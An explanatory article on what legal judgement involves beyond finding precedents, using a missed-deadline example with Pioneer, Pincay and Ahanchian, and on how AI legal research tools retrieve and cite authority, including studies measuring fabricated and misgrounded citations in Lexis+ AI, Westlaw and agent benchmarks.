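# What AI legal research tools capture of legal judgement beyond retrieving precedents

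## What does legal reasoning involve besides finding precedents?

AI legal research tools write prose answers to legal questions asked in ordinary language, citing cases and statutes in support. They find the law that bears on a client's problem, which lawyers once did with printed digests and later with keyword searches. Finding that law is one part of legal reasoning. Much of the rest is judgement about facts, people and procedure, and lawyers have written down far less of it.

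In the United States and England, court decisions are a source of law. A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts must or may follow, depending on which court issued it. In the US federal system, cases begin in district courts. Above them are thirteen courts of appeals, most of which cover a region called a circuit, and above those is the Supreme Court. A federal district judge in California must follow Ninth Circuit decisions, which are binding authority there, but may choose whether to follow decisions from the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi), which are only persuasive. In continental Europe, legislation is the primary source of law, and earlier decisions are mostly persuasive rather than formally binding.

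Binding authority can outweigh any number of contrary cases. Mooney (2019), in *Deadlines in Civil Litigation*, describes the case of Bobby Chen, who sued Baltimore officials for accidentally demolishing his house and then failed to deliver the court papers in time. One judge gave him sixty more days, but the case passed to a second judge, who dismissed it because a Fourth Circuit decision allowed no such extension without good cause. The second judge followed that decision while acknowledging that every other circuit disagreed with it.

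The binding part of a precedent is its holding, the point of law the court decided, and not its passing remarks. Courts seldom label their holdings, so lawyers in later cases argue about how broadly a holding applies. They also argue about whether it sets a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a 30-day deadline to appeal, fixes the result once the facts are known, while a standard, such as "good cause", requires weighing the circumstances.

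### A lawyer misses a deadline

Suppose the other side in a federal civil case has moved for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. The written opposition is due on Tuesday, but the client's lawyer has put Thursday in the calendar, loses another day to a computer fault, and files on Friday. If the judge refuses the late filing, the client may lose without the judge having read his side.

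A search turns up the governing text at once. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 6(b) lets a judge extend most deadlines for good cause. Once the deadline has passed, the lawyer must also show that the cause of the lateness was "excusable neglect". The leading case on that phrase is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pioneer Investment Services Co. v. Brunswick Associates Limited Partnership* (1993), in which a lawyer filed his clients' claims against a bankrupt company twenty days late. By five votes to four, the Court held that a lawyer's carelessness can be excusable. It told judges to consider all the relevant circumstances and named four:

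1. the danger of prejudice, meaning unfair harm to the other side;
2. how long the delay was and what it did to the proceedings;
3. the reason for it, including whether the late party could have controlled it;
4. whether the late party acted in good faith.

Strictly, that holding concerned a bankruptcy rule, but the drafters had modelled it on civil Rule 6(b), from which the Court reasoned at length. In *Pincay v. Andrews* (2004), the Ninth Circuit treated the four factors as the test wherever the federal rules use the phrase.

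Similar cases are also easy to find. The closest is the Ninth Circuit's *Ahanchian v. Xenon Pictures, Inc* (2010), in which the appeals court excused a lawyer who filed an opposition three days late after a calendar mistake and computer trouble. The same court had earlier excused a lawyer who went abroad, missed his deadline and took sixteen days after his return to contact the court, citing jet lag and a pile of mail. A Seventh Circuit decision from 1996 went the other way. The lawyer had asked for more time under a rule that allows no extensions, and the time to appeal ran out while he waited. The court dismissed the appeal and said that if this neglect was excusable, it could hardly imagine neglect that was not.

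A lawyer who has found the rule, the test and cases that support both sides still has to work out what the facts mean in context, what the judge has discretion to do with them, what question the procedure puts before the court, and how people in that particular institution usually behave.

### The context of the facts

The *Pioneer* factors have no fixed weights. The lawyer who missed the deadline in that case argued that he had just left his law firm and could not get at the file, and that the bankruptcy court had put the deadline in a notice about a creditors' meeting, where few readers would look for it. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the first excuse little weight and based its decision on the second. No text ranks the two excuses. The Court relied on its sense of what is ordinary in bankruptcy practice, where courts normally announce such a deadline prominently and explain what it means.

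The opponent's conduct also matters, though it is not one of the four factors. The defendants in *Ahanchian* filed their motion on the last permitted day with roughly 1,000 pages of exhibits. That left the plaintiff eight days to respond, three of them over the Labor Day weekend. His lawyer had earlier agreed to give the defendants more time, but they refused when he asked for one week in return. In their court papers, they wondered whether he was on vacation in Mexico, when he was a delegate at a party's national convention. The Ninth Circuit devoted a section of its opinion to this conduct, which it thought may have contributed to the trial judge's errors.

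A lawyer assessing a request for a deadline extension draws on phone calls, emails and what each side has conceded before, and very little of that reaches a database. In *Judge AI*, an experiment with language models in the role of judge, Posner and Saran (2026) point out that published cases omit the factual record and usually some of the briefs, and that the vast majority of disputes end without a published opinion. Deadline extensions are probably an extreme case, because a judge can grant three extra days in one line, while a refusal tends to produce an appellate opinion only when someone loses the case because of it and appeals. The similar cases that a search returns are therefore skewed towards refusals that decided the case.

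### Discretion

Discretion is a judge's authority to choose among several lawful outcomes. The bankruptcy court in *Pioneer* found no harm to the debtor, no disruption and no bad faith, but still refused the late claims because it gave more weight to the lawyer's control over the delay. Five justices accepted the same findings and reached the opposite result. The four dissenters, led by Justice O'Connor, would have asked first whether the lawyer was blameless enough, and would have considered the consequences of the delay only if so.

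Appeals courts normally review the weighing for abuse of discretion rather than repeat it. They reverse if the trial judge applied the wrong legal rule, or applied the right one in a way that is illogical, implausible or unsupported by the record. Opposite decisions on much the same facts can therefore both stand.

Legal reasoning also involves discretion, as *Pincay* shows. A paralegal at a large law firm told the lawyer that he had 60 days to appeal. That period applies only when the government is a party, which it was not, so the limit was 30 days. The trial judge excused the mistake. Eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit reheard the matter and upheld his decision by eight votes to three, though the majority called the misreading "egregious". The majority also said they would have been hard pressed to reverse him if he had refused to excuse it.

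The First Circuit faced almost the same error in 2001. A lawyer for a group of unions thought the limit was 60 days and filed one day late, with little danger of prejudice to anyone. The trial judge refused the extension, and the appeals court deferred to that decision. Part of the difference between this outcome and the one in *Pincay* was legal, so the comparison shows less about judges' discretion than it seems to. Mooney counts seven circuits, including the First, that hold that misreading a clear rule can never be excusable, and only two, the Ninth and the D.C. Circuit, that expressly reject that position. Mooney proposed rewriting the federal rules to end the split, but the amendments that took effect in December 2025 left Rule 6 unchanged (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, *Amendments to Federal Rules*, 2025). The *Pincay* majority's own concession is better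 evidence about discretion, because there the law and the facts stay fixed and only the judge's choice varies.

Judge Kozinski, dissenting in *Pincay*, thought this intolerable. He asked whether it would be just to tell the next litigant that he lost because he "happened to draw the wrong district judge". The majority answered that the trial judge is better placed to assess things like the lawyer's usual diligence, the quality of the lawyers over fifteen years of litigation, and the other side's habit of exploiting petty mistakes. Both points seem right. The trial judge's local knowledge is a good reason to let that judge decide, but it doesn't help litigants predict the result.

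Discretion still has limits. The trial judge in *Ahanchian* looked only at the reason for the delay and ignored the other three factors. The three cases he cited were real, but the two from the Fifth and Sixth Circuits did not bind him, and the one from the Ninth Circuit was beside the point. The Ninth Circuit reversed because he had passed over its binding decisions requiring the full test.

### Procedure

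Procedural posture is the stage and form in which a question reaches a court, and it determines what the court may decide and how strictly. A court applies different tests to the same three-day delay depending on when and how the lawyer raises it.

| Situation | Provision | What the lawyer must show |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline has not yet passed | Civil Rule 6(b)(1)(A) | Good cause |
| The deadline has passed | Civil Rule 6(b)(1)(B) | Good cause and excusable neglect, by motion |
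| The court has already entered judgment | Civil Rule 60(b)(1) | Mistake, surprise or excusable neglect, within a year |
| The time to appeal has run out | Appellate Rule 4(a)(5) | Excusable neglect or good cause, within a further 30 days |
| The missed deadline was for a new-trial motion | Civil Rule 6(b)(2) | Nothing helps: the court may not extend the time |

A research tool can retrieve each row, but someone has to recognise which row the case belongs in, and even judges disagree about that. In *Ahanchian*, the lawyer thought he was asking the judge to accept a late paper, while the judge treated the request as one to reconsider an earlier ruling under Rule 60(b).

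A precedent's weight also depends on its procedural posture. *Pincay* held that a judge who excuses a lawyer for misreading a clear deadline acts within his discretion. The next judge may therefore excuse a similar mistake but doesn't have to, so the case helps a lawyer less than a quick reading suggests. *Ahanchian* is stronger authority for our lawyer because the appeals court reversed a refusal to grant relief. Even so, a judge who considers all four factors before refusing avoids the error that led to that reversal.

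### The habits of an institution

Courts differ in their routines, some of which are published. In 2008, a party in the federal court in Los Angeles could have as few as seven days to oppose a motion, while every other district in the Ninth Circuit guaranteed at least fourteen. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires lawyers to confer with the other side before asking for more time. It prefers an agreed motion to a private stipulation, gives opponents at most three days to respond, and ordinarily holds no hearing. Such local rules can conflict with national ones. The Ninth Circuit (2026) considered a case in which lawyers joined a few days before the fixed deadline for a new-trial motion and still had to follow a local rule on conferring with their opponents. It found that they had made reasonable efforts, and repeated its view that courts should read procedural rules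 liberally so that cases are tried on their merits.

Other habits aren't written in any rule book. The judge in *Ahanchian* had already refused two extensions that both sides had agreed to in the same case. A lawyer who practised regularly in that courtroom would probably have expected a third refusal and worked through the weekend. A newcomer relying on treatises would have read that judges normally grant requests made before the deadline, unless there is bad faith or prejudice to the other side.

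These habits affect whether to ask at all. In our example the lawyer has to ask, since the whole case depends on the late paper. If the paper were a short reply brief that added little, it might be wiser to leave it out and save the judge's patience for something that matters. Asking also requires the lawyer to explain the mistake in writing, which opponents can attack. When the *Ahanchian* lawyer explained his calendar error, his opponents suggested that his account was disingenuous. The first step is usually to call the opposing lawyer, whose answer depends on how the two have treated each other so far.

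### What theorists say judgement consists of

Legal theorists have long disagreed about how judges get from the legal materials to a decision. Formalism holds that judges decide by applying legal rules. Realism, which took shape in the United States in the early twentieth century, holds that judges are also influenced by policy, ideology, common morality or what Posner and Saran call "psychological quirks". Experiments with sitting judges give realism some support. Between 1949 and 1967, four writers offered more exact accounts of the judgement involved, and each account fits some aspect of the deadline case.

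Edward Levi, in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), held that "the basic pattern of legal reasoning is reasoning by example". A lawyer sees a likeness between two cases, states the rule implicit in the first, and applies it to the second. The hard step is deciding whether the cases are alike. Levi's main illustration was the line of cases on when a manufacturer is liable to a stranger injured by its product. Courts began with a narrow class of inherently dangerous things, such as a mislabelled poison, and extended it by comparing one object with the next until it included a car with a defective wheel, so the rule changed as judges applied it. Similarly, our lawyer has to decide whether a wrong calendar entry is more like the jet lag or the plain misreading, and ranking search results by similarity doesn't settle which similarity counts.

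In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart traced the difficulty to rules themselves. If a rule forbids vehicles in a park, it clearly covers a car, but a bicycle or a toy car is doubtful. Hart called this fringe of uncertainty around a settled core "open texture". It exists because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided how to treat the ones they miss. Sometimes they leave the matter open on purpose, by writing a standard such as reasonable care. "Excusable neglect" is another such standard. The *Pioneer* majority made a very similar point against the dissent, that a shorter list of factors would only move the argument to how to apply the remaining ones, and that only a bright-line rule would end it. Hart thought most cases fall in the core, so he was not a sceptic about rules, but he believed that in the fringe judges make a choice the law has not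 made for them.

In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the legal realist Karl Llewellyn tried to explain why lawyers can predict appeals courts fairly well even though precedents are so flexible. He listed sixty-four ways of handling a precedent, from following it to confining it to its facts, most of them respectable. He argued that shared training and a bench whose ways local lawyers know help keep results steady, but that "situation sense" matters most. By this he meant an experienced judge's grasp of the type of situation behind a dispute and of a sensible way to run it. Judge Berzon relied on this kind of knowledge in her separate opinion in *Pincay*, where she thought a sound calendaring system that fails once deserves more sympathy than a lawyer who lets court orders pile up unread. That distinction comes from knowing how law offices work. Judge Kozinski also knew law offices but saw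 both failures as ways of shirking the same duty, so judges with situation sense can still disagree.

In "The Model of Rules" (1967), Ronald Dworkin argued that judges are still under legal obligation when the rules run out, because the law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies or does not, whereas a principle has weight and favours a particular outcome. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889 in which a young man murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court denied him the property on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin also separated a strong sense of discretion from two weak ones. A sergeant ordered to pick his five most experienced men has discretion only in the weak senses, since he must use judgement and perhaps nobody will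 review his choice, but he can still choose wrongly. He has discretion in the strong sense if he is told to pick any five.

On this account, the judge with the late paper has discretion only in the weak senses. The *Pioneer* factors bind him, and so does the principle that courts should decide cases on their merits. An appeals court would uphold either answer, but this shows only that his answer is final. One of the two may still be the better reading of the law. Hart replied, in a postscript published in 1994 after his death, that principles narrow the choice but don't always remove it. The dispute remains open, and it matters to anyone who builds or buys a research tool. If Dworkin is right, the existing materials already contain an answer to the lawyer's question and a program that reads them better will come closer to it, but if Hart is right, some questions have no answer until a judge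 rules.

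## How do AI research tools find and cite cases, and where do errors enter?

A research tool can use only the law available to it, whether or not the law already answers the lawyer's question. Suppose a lawyer asks, "Can a federal court in California accept an opposition filed three days late because the lawyer entered the wrong date in his calendar?" The reply depends first on whether the tool looks anything up.

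### Answering from memory

A language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and it retains details of particular cases only as a by-product. A chatbot without a search function can draw only on what the model retained. Citations are a weak point because they follow a fixed pattern of two party names, a volume number, an abbreviated law report title, a page, a court and a year. A model that has learned this pattern can complete it for a case that never existed. The model tends to get famous cases right because they appear often in the training text, while an obscure order about a late brief may have left hardly any trace.

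Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight successive default models of ChatGPT draft 92 legal documents and checked the more than 8,000 case citations that resulted. They classed "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" as fabricated. The case printed on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Later models also cited less famous cases, so a lawyer is less likely to notice an error from memory. Other courts had cited the median case named by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o.

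### From question to cited answer

AI legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and the model writes its answer from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to taking an open-book exam.

Before anyone asks a question, the provider cuts its opinions, statutes and rules into passages, because whole opinions are too long to match against one sentence. A cut between Civil Rule 6(b)(1) and Rule 6(b)(2), for example, separates the power to extend a missed deadline from the exception for new-trial motions. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) compared ways of splitting Germany's civil code. Fixed-length pieces routinely separated a rule's conditions from its consequences, and keeping the code's own sections and subsections intact gave the best results. None of the methods followed cross-references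 between sections. *StrucChunk* (2026) offers a partial remedy by keeping clauses whole and putting the headings above a provision at the start of its passage.

The tool can search these passages by keyword or by meaning. Keyword search typically uses a formula called BM25, which raises a passage's score for every word it shares with the question. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long passages lose points for their length. Keyword search would work badly for our question, which doesn't contain the name of the standard that governs it, "excusable neglect". For search by meaning, a separate model converts every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose lists are closest. This can match "entered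 the wrong date in his calendar" to an opinion about a "calendaring error".

Keyword search sometimes works better than search by meaning, though. In *When Rules Learn* (2026), BM25 found more of the relevant cases in a Chinese collection, on average, than three embedding models, two of which had extra training on legal text. Legal vocabulary is often exact, so a search that treats near-synonyms as similar loses information.

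A tool can also run both searches and merge the results, as *StrucChunk* does with reciprocal rank fusion. A passage gets 1/(*k* + *r*) points from each search, where *r* is its position in that search's list and *k* is a constant, usually 60, and the tool adds the points. A passage that comes third in both lists scores 2/63, or 0.0317, which beats the 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, of a passage that comes first by keyword and tenth by meaning.

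None of these scores measures legal weight. A Fifth Circuit passage about a calendar error can outrank the Ninth Circuit decision that binds the judge because its wording is closer to the query. To correct for this, the tool needs each document labelled by court, date and jurisdiction so that it can filter or reorder the list. *LawCompass* (2026), a legal research system, prioritises higher-ranking authority, but only where its sources come with such labels.

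The language model then receives the best passages along with the question and writes an answer. Some systems produce the citations along with the text, while others may attach sources afterwards. Providers seldom disclose which method they use.

As a last step, a careful tool checks each case in a citator, a database that shows whether later courts have followed, limited or overruled it. Editors at the commercial citators, such as Shepard's on LexisNexis and KeyCite on Westlaw, read later decisions and attach coloured flags, but *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) describes two earlier comparisons in which the commercial services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatment. Free databases have no flags. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) gives this as the reason its tool searches old briefs and internal guidance instead of case law, and notes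 that appeals courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions.

Language models can't yet replace the editors, at least judging by 2025 models. Demir and Canbaz gave four of them the paragraphs in which a later court discussed an earlier case, for 239 pairs of cases, and asked how the later court had treated the earlier case. The best model chose the right one of five broad categories 79.1% of the time.

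### Where the errors enter

Magesh and colleagues asked three commercial tools 202 questions between March and May 2024 and compared the wrong answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. The tools were Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three will have changed since, so the examples are better evidence of how the steps can fail than of how today's products perform.

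Sometimes the tool fails to retrieve the governing authority. Asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. For a bar exam practice question about whether a court should dismiss a suit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, probably because it searched before the issue had been identified as negligence. Good retrieval requires some legal analysis first. Similarity search also returns results when no relevant source exists. When researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the order uses the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's surname is Luther.

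Other errors concern a source's authority. An appellate opinion that reverses a ruling usually describes that ruling first, and a passage taken from the description can look like law. Westlaw's tool reported that a California court had found a covenant against running a grocery store potentially unenforceable, but that was the trial judge's view, which the appeals court reversed. In another answer, the tool attributed a three-judge panel's holding to the full Ninth Circuit, which had overruled it. Dissents can be misread in the same way. Judge Kozinski's dissent in *Pincay* discusses the same facts as the majority in much the same vocabulary. Once a splitter has separated one of its paragraphs from the heading, little in the text shows that it comes from the dissent.

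AI tools can also rely on overruled cases without a citator warning. Asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the U.S. Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It took the standard from a description of *Casey* in *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, the case it cited, which was still good law and had a positive symbol in Shepard's. A citator flag applies only to the cited case, so it gives no warning about an overruled case described inside it. Magesh and colleagues also saw Westlaw's tool state propositions from overruled cases with no citation beside them. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing and left out any with a red flag, which would make the least reliable sentences the hardest to check.

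Models can misidentify which case was overruled even when given the overruling decision. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models the full text of U.S. Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled earlier ones and asked which case or cases each had overruled. Across 236 opinions with a median length of about 17,600 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro was fully right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. Some of the wrong answers named a case that the opinion merely mentioned. GPT-5 scored 82% on opinions since 1954 but 35% on those before 1882, though only 17 opinions were that old.

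The model can also misstate the contents of the right document. Westlaw's tool stated that under *Robers v. United States* a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite. In describing *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over the online game Second Life, it presented the defendant company's announcement about players' property rights as the court's own position. Both cases are real and relevant, so a lawyer has to read them to notice the errors.

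The most common causes of error differed between products. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or a misgrounded citation, one whose source does not support the point. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and reasoning errors to 28%. For Westlaw's tool, the shares were 20% and 61%. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI far more than Westlaw's tool. The researchers had to infer these shares because they could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages the model received.

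### Searching more than once

A research agent is a language model that chooses each next step, such as running another search or opening a document, until it answers. Unlike a single search, it can use what it finds to decide where to look next. For the late paper, an agent could search for calendar errors, find in an early result that the governing phrase is "excusable neglect", search for that phrase in the Ninth Circuit, open *Ahanchian*, and then look up the cases the court relied on.

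*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models as agents on 413 questions written by practising US lawyers. Each agent could search the web, search court opinions in the free database CourtListener, fetch and store pages, query what it had stored, and submit an answer. An answer passed only if it met every item on a lawyer's checklist and its citations passed a check. In a companion run with no tools and a single attempt, the pass rate fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. Most of what these agents got right evidently came from finding and reading legal authorities.

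Searching more did not make the models more reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns, about twelve per question, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took nearly a hundred and passed 15.5%. One sample question concerned a Virginia haulage firm that wanted to stop paying for leased trailers with broken refrigeration. Kimi made 174 tool calls and met every item on the checklist, but cited no authority. Claude made 38 calls and cited eight authorities, all of which checked out, but missed one required point. Grok 4.3, from xAI, never opened the case-law database and earned 76% of the marks using web pages.

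The agents had the most trouble with conflicting authority. Pooled across the models, 20.4% of answers passed when a question required reconciling several sources, compared with 29.9% otherwise, and every model showed this gap. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average, which suggests that agents with search are less prone to relying on overruled cases than the 2024 and 2025 results would imply. Newer models have raised the top score to 55.77% on the November live ranking, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), but reconciliation was still the hardest category.

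Some developers have added structure to the loop. In *LawCompass*, one component plans the research, another runs the searches and a third writes the report. *LawThinker* (2026) checks each step's legal content, relevance to the facts and compliance with procedure as it works. On a set of simulated legal scenarios, it scored 24% better than a model answering directly and 11% better than systems with a fixed sequence of steps. Thomson Reuters has connected models to Westlaw and Practical Law for testing, using its own agent system (Hron and Schwarz, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*). That access should help particularly with citator flags, which the agents in *Legal Research Bench* lacked.

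### Five kinds of wrong citation

Liu and colleagues read court decisions and filings that involved wrong citations and sorted the errors into five kinds.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A plaintiff without a lawyer, in federal court in Nevada, cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York case. |
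| Wrong page | A citation points to page 511 of a volume when the passage is on page 514. Liu and colleagues constructed this one for their test set. |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence on courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct from *Chambers v. NASCO*. The words are not in the opinion. |
| Misrepresented content | A defence lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show precisely what the defamatory words were and who said them. The opinion doesn't address the point. |

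Non-existent citations and citations with mismatched names are both fabricated, and looking up the reference usually exposes them. A citation that misrepresents a case's content is misgrounded, and finding the error means reading the case. Wrong page numbers are hard to check because free databases often lack the page numbers of the printed reports.

A citation can avoid all five faults and still mislead. A brief could quote *Casey* word for word, from the right page, for what the Court held in 1992, even though the Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. The categories cover whether a citation matches its source, but not whether that source governs the case at hand.

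### Hallucination as a failure of warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, propose to count that kind of error as a hallucination too. Their test asks whether a legal claim has a warrant, which they define as a relation between three things: the claim, the authority offered for it, and the legal context. The context includes the court, the date and the procedural posture. An authority warrants a claim if it meets all of these conditions:

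- it exists;
- it supports the proposition;
- it applies in that context;
- it is current on that date;
- it has the status the answer gives it, so that a persuasive case does not appear as a binding one.

Only consequential claims count, meaning those that could change what the user does.

Their main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether he has 30 days to appeal. A tool that answers yes and cites Appellate Rule 4(a)(1)(A) has cited a real, relevant rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next subparagraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The paralegal in *Pincay* made the same mistake in reverse. A warranted answer gives the ordinary rule, notes the exception and applies it.

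Taranukhin and Shwartz score whether each claim is warranted separately from the response as a whole. Depending on what the authorities support, a good response may answer the question, narrow it, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct a false premise or abstain. A blanket refusal makes no unwarranted claim, but it fails as a response if a useful answer was available.

The researchers tried the scheme on six prompts, writing three answers to each by hand. All eighteen answers cited or referred to genuine, relevant sources. Six of them stated a default rule or accepted the user's premise, and only one of those was warranted, because the facts happened to fit the default. The exercise shows that the labels can separate a relevant source from a governing one, but not how often real tools fail, since the researchers wrote the answers to produce the contrast, as they acknowledge.

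The definition covers much of what a lawyer does with a case after finding it. A tool might make three claims about the late paper that would pass checks for existence and relevance but still be wrong. "Rule 60(b) governs your request" gets the procedural posture wrong, because the court has not entered judgment. "The Seventh Circuit's 1996 decision controls" gets the decision's status wrong. "*Pincay* requires the judge to excuse your mistake" is not supported by the case, since the Ninth Circuit held only that a judge may.

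But applying the labels also takes judgement. Annotators must decide whether a source supports a claim by inference, or only in part, which is close to what lawyers argue about in court. Taranukhin and Shwartz expect legal annotators to agree less on inference, later treatment and posture than on whether a source exists, and they want the disagreement published. They answer critics who say the law is too contested for such scoring by arguing that a tool should get credit for identifying a conflict and lose credit for presenting one side as settled. That seems right, though annotators still have to recognise the conflict. They estimate that a first set of 250 prompts would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time.

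The proposal does not assess how strong an argument is. Under it, a tool has a warrant for an analogy if it presents the analogy as an argument and discloses contrary authority, whether or not the argument would win. "A wrong calendar entry resembles the one in *Ahanchian*" and "a wrong calendar entry resembles jet lag" could therefore score the same, though Levi thought that choosing between such likenesses was the hard part of legal reasoning. None of the six trial prompts depended on a standard that requires weighing factors. The areas that Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend for a first benchmark, such as appeal deadlines and eligibility thresholds for benefits, also tend to involve rules rather than standards.

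Discretion fits awkwardly into the scheme, which labels a claim "unsettled" when valid sources conflict or no controlling source resolves the issue. The law on the late paper is fairly settled because the *Pioneer* factors control, but how this judge will weigh them remains open. On Hart's view, a tool that only sets out the factors has given all that the law provides. If Dworkin is right, the tool has stopped short of the answer, and this test gives no extra credit for going further.

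## How often do the tools cite cases wrongly?

Nobody has yet run Taranukhin and Shwartz's test of legal warrant on the tools that lawyers use. Researchers have checked simpler things, such as whether a cited case exists, whether an answer contains a false statement, or whether it meets every item on a lawyer's checklist. They have found errors in from just over 1% of a model's citations to more than four in five answers, depending on what they checked and when.

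### Lexis and Westlaw in 2024

The best-known figures come from Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, who tested the tools in spring 2024 and published the results in a journal in 2025. At the time of the tests, LexisNexis was advertising "hallucination-free" citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". To test such claims fairly, the researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before testing the tools, so they could not later drop the ones the tools handled well.

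Eighty of the questions covered general research, including practice questions for the bar exam. Seventy depended on a particular court or date, and thirty asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case that would let prosecutors charge a pedestrian with theft for absorbing sunlight on its way to someone's solar panels.

The researchers graded every answer by hand, first for correctness. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, but a partial answer with no false statements counted as correct. They then checked whether each correct answer was grounded, meaning that its main propositions cited sources that support them and apply in the relevant court. Correct, grounded answers counted as accurate, and incorrect or misgrounded ones as hallucinated. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.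 To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85.4% of them.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters' own articles on legal practice, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its answers were incomplete. If incomplete answers are excluded, the hallucination rates are about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 45% for Ask Practical Law AI. Counting all answers, all three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a search step.

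Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If one false statement makes an answer count as wrong, longer answers will be wrong more often even when each sentence is equally reliable.

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused access to it, and this drew some of the early criticism. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the "nearly zero" remark the researchers quoted and disputed was about this untested tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and LawNext reported that the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the Lexis rate.

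Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's tests showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. He suspected that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions are not a representative sample. They chose hard questions because lawyers most need research for those, and they point out that only the providers know what customers ask. Both figures could be right for different questions, but Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions or grades with the reply, so outsiders cannot check the 90% figure.

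Jeff Pfeifer, a LexisNexis executive, told Legal Dive that his company's data suggested a much lower rate too. LexisNexis also defended a narrower promise in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which offered "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. In practice, this means that the link opens a real document. The citation to *Luther v. Locke* meets that standard even though Lexis+ AI credited the case to a fictional judge. The page's full title advertises Lexis+ AI as accurate more than three times as often as a Thomson Reuters product, but that product was Ask Practical Law AI, not Westlaw's main tool.

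### The products that replaced them

The 2024 rates describe software that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have since replaced. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the researchers finished testing it. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that LexisNexis then introduced Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters introduced CoCounsel on Westlaw in August 2025. No independent group appears to have tested either product on the 202 questions.

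There is some evidence that the newer products still make mistakes. In April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The cases cited in the brief were real. One brief doesn't show how often such errors occur.

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) scored Thomson Reuters' own model at 88.9% on long legal research tasks, against 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The company graded the models under its own scheme, and the scores don't measure how often the product that lawyers buy cites a case wrongly.

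The nearest thing to a retest is a study of statutory surveys, which compare the law on one point across all fifty states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the survey tools inside Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, along with STARA, a research tool from the researchers' own group at Stanford. Daniel Ho, the senior researcher on the 2024 study, is one of the paper's four authors. The test used 1,647 yes/no questions from a compilation of state unemployment insurance law that takes attorneys at the U.S. Department of Labor more than six months to prepare each year.

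| Tool | Right answers | Share of true "yes" states it found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

The researchers calculated that answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. The best ordinary RAG system from an earlier study scored 66%, slightly ahead of both commercial tools.

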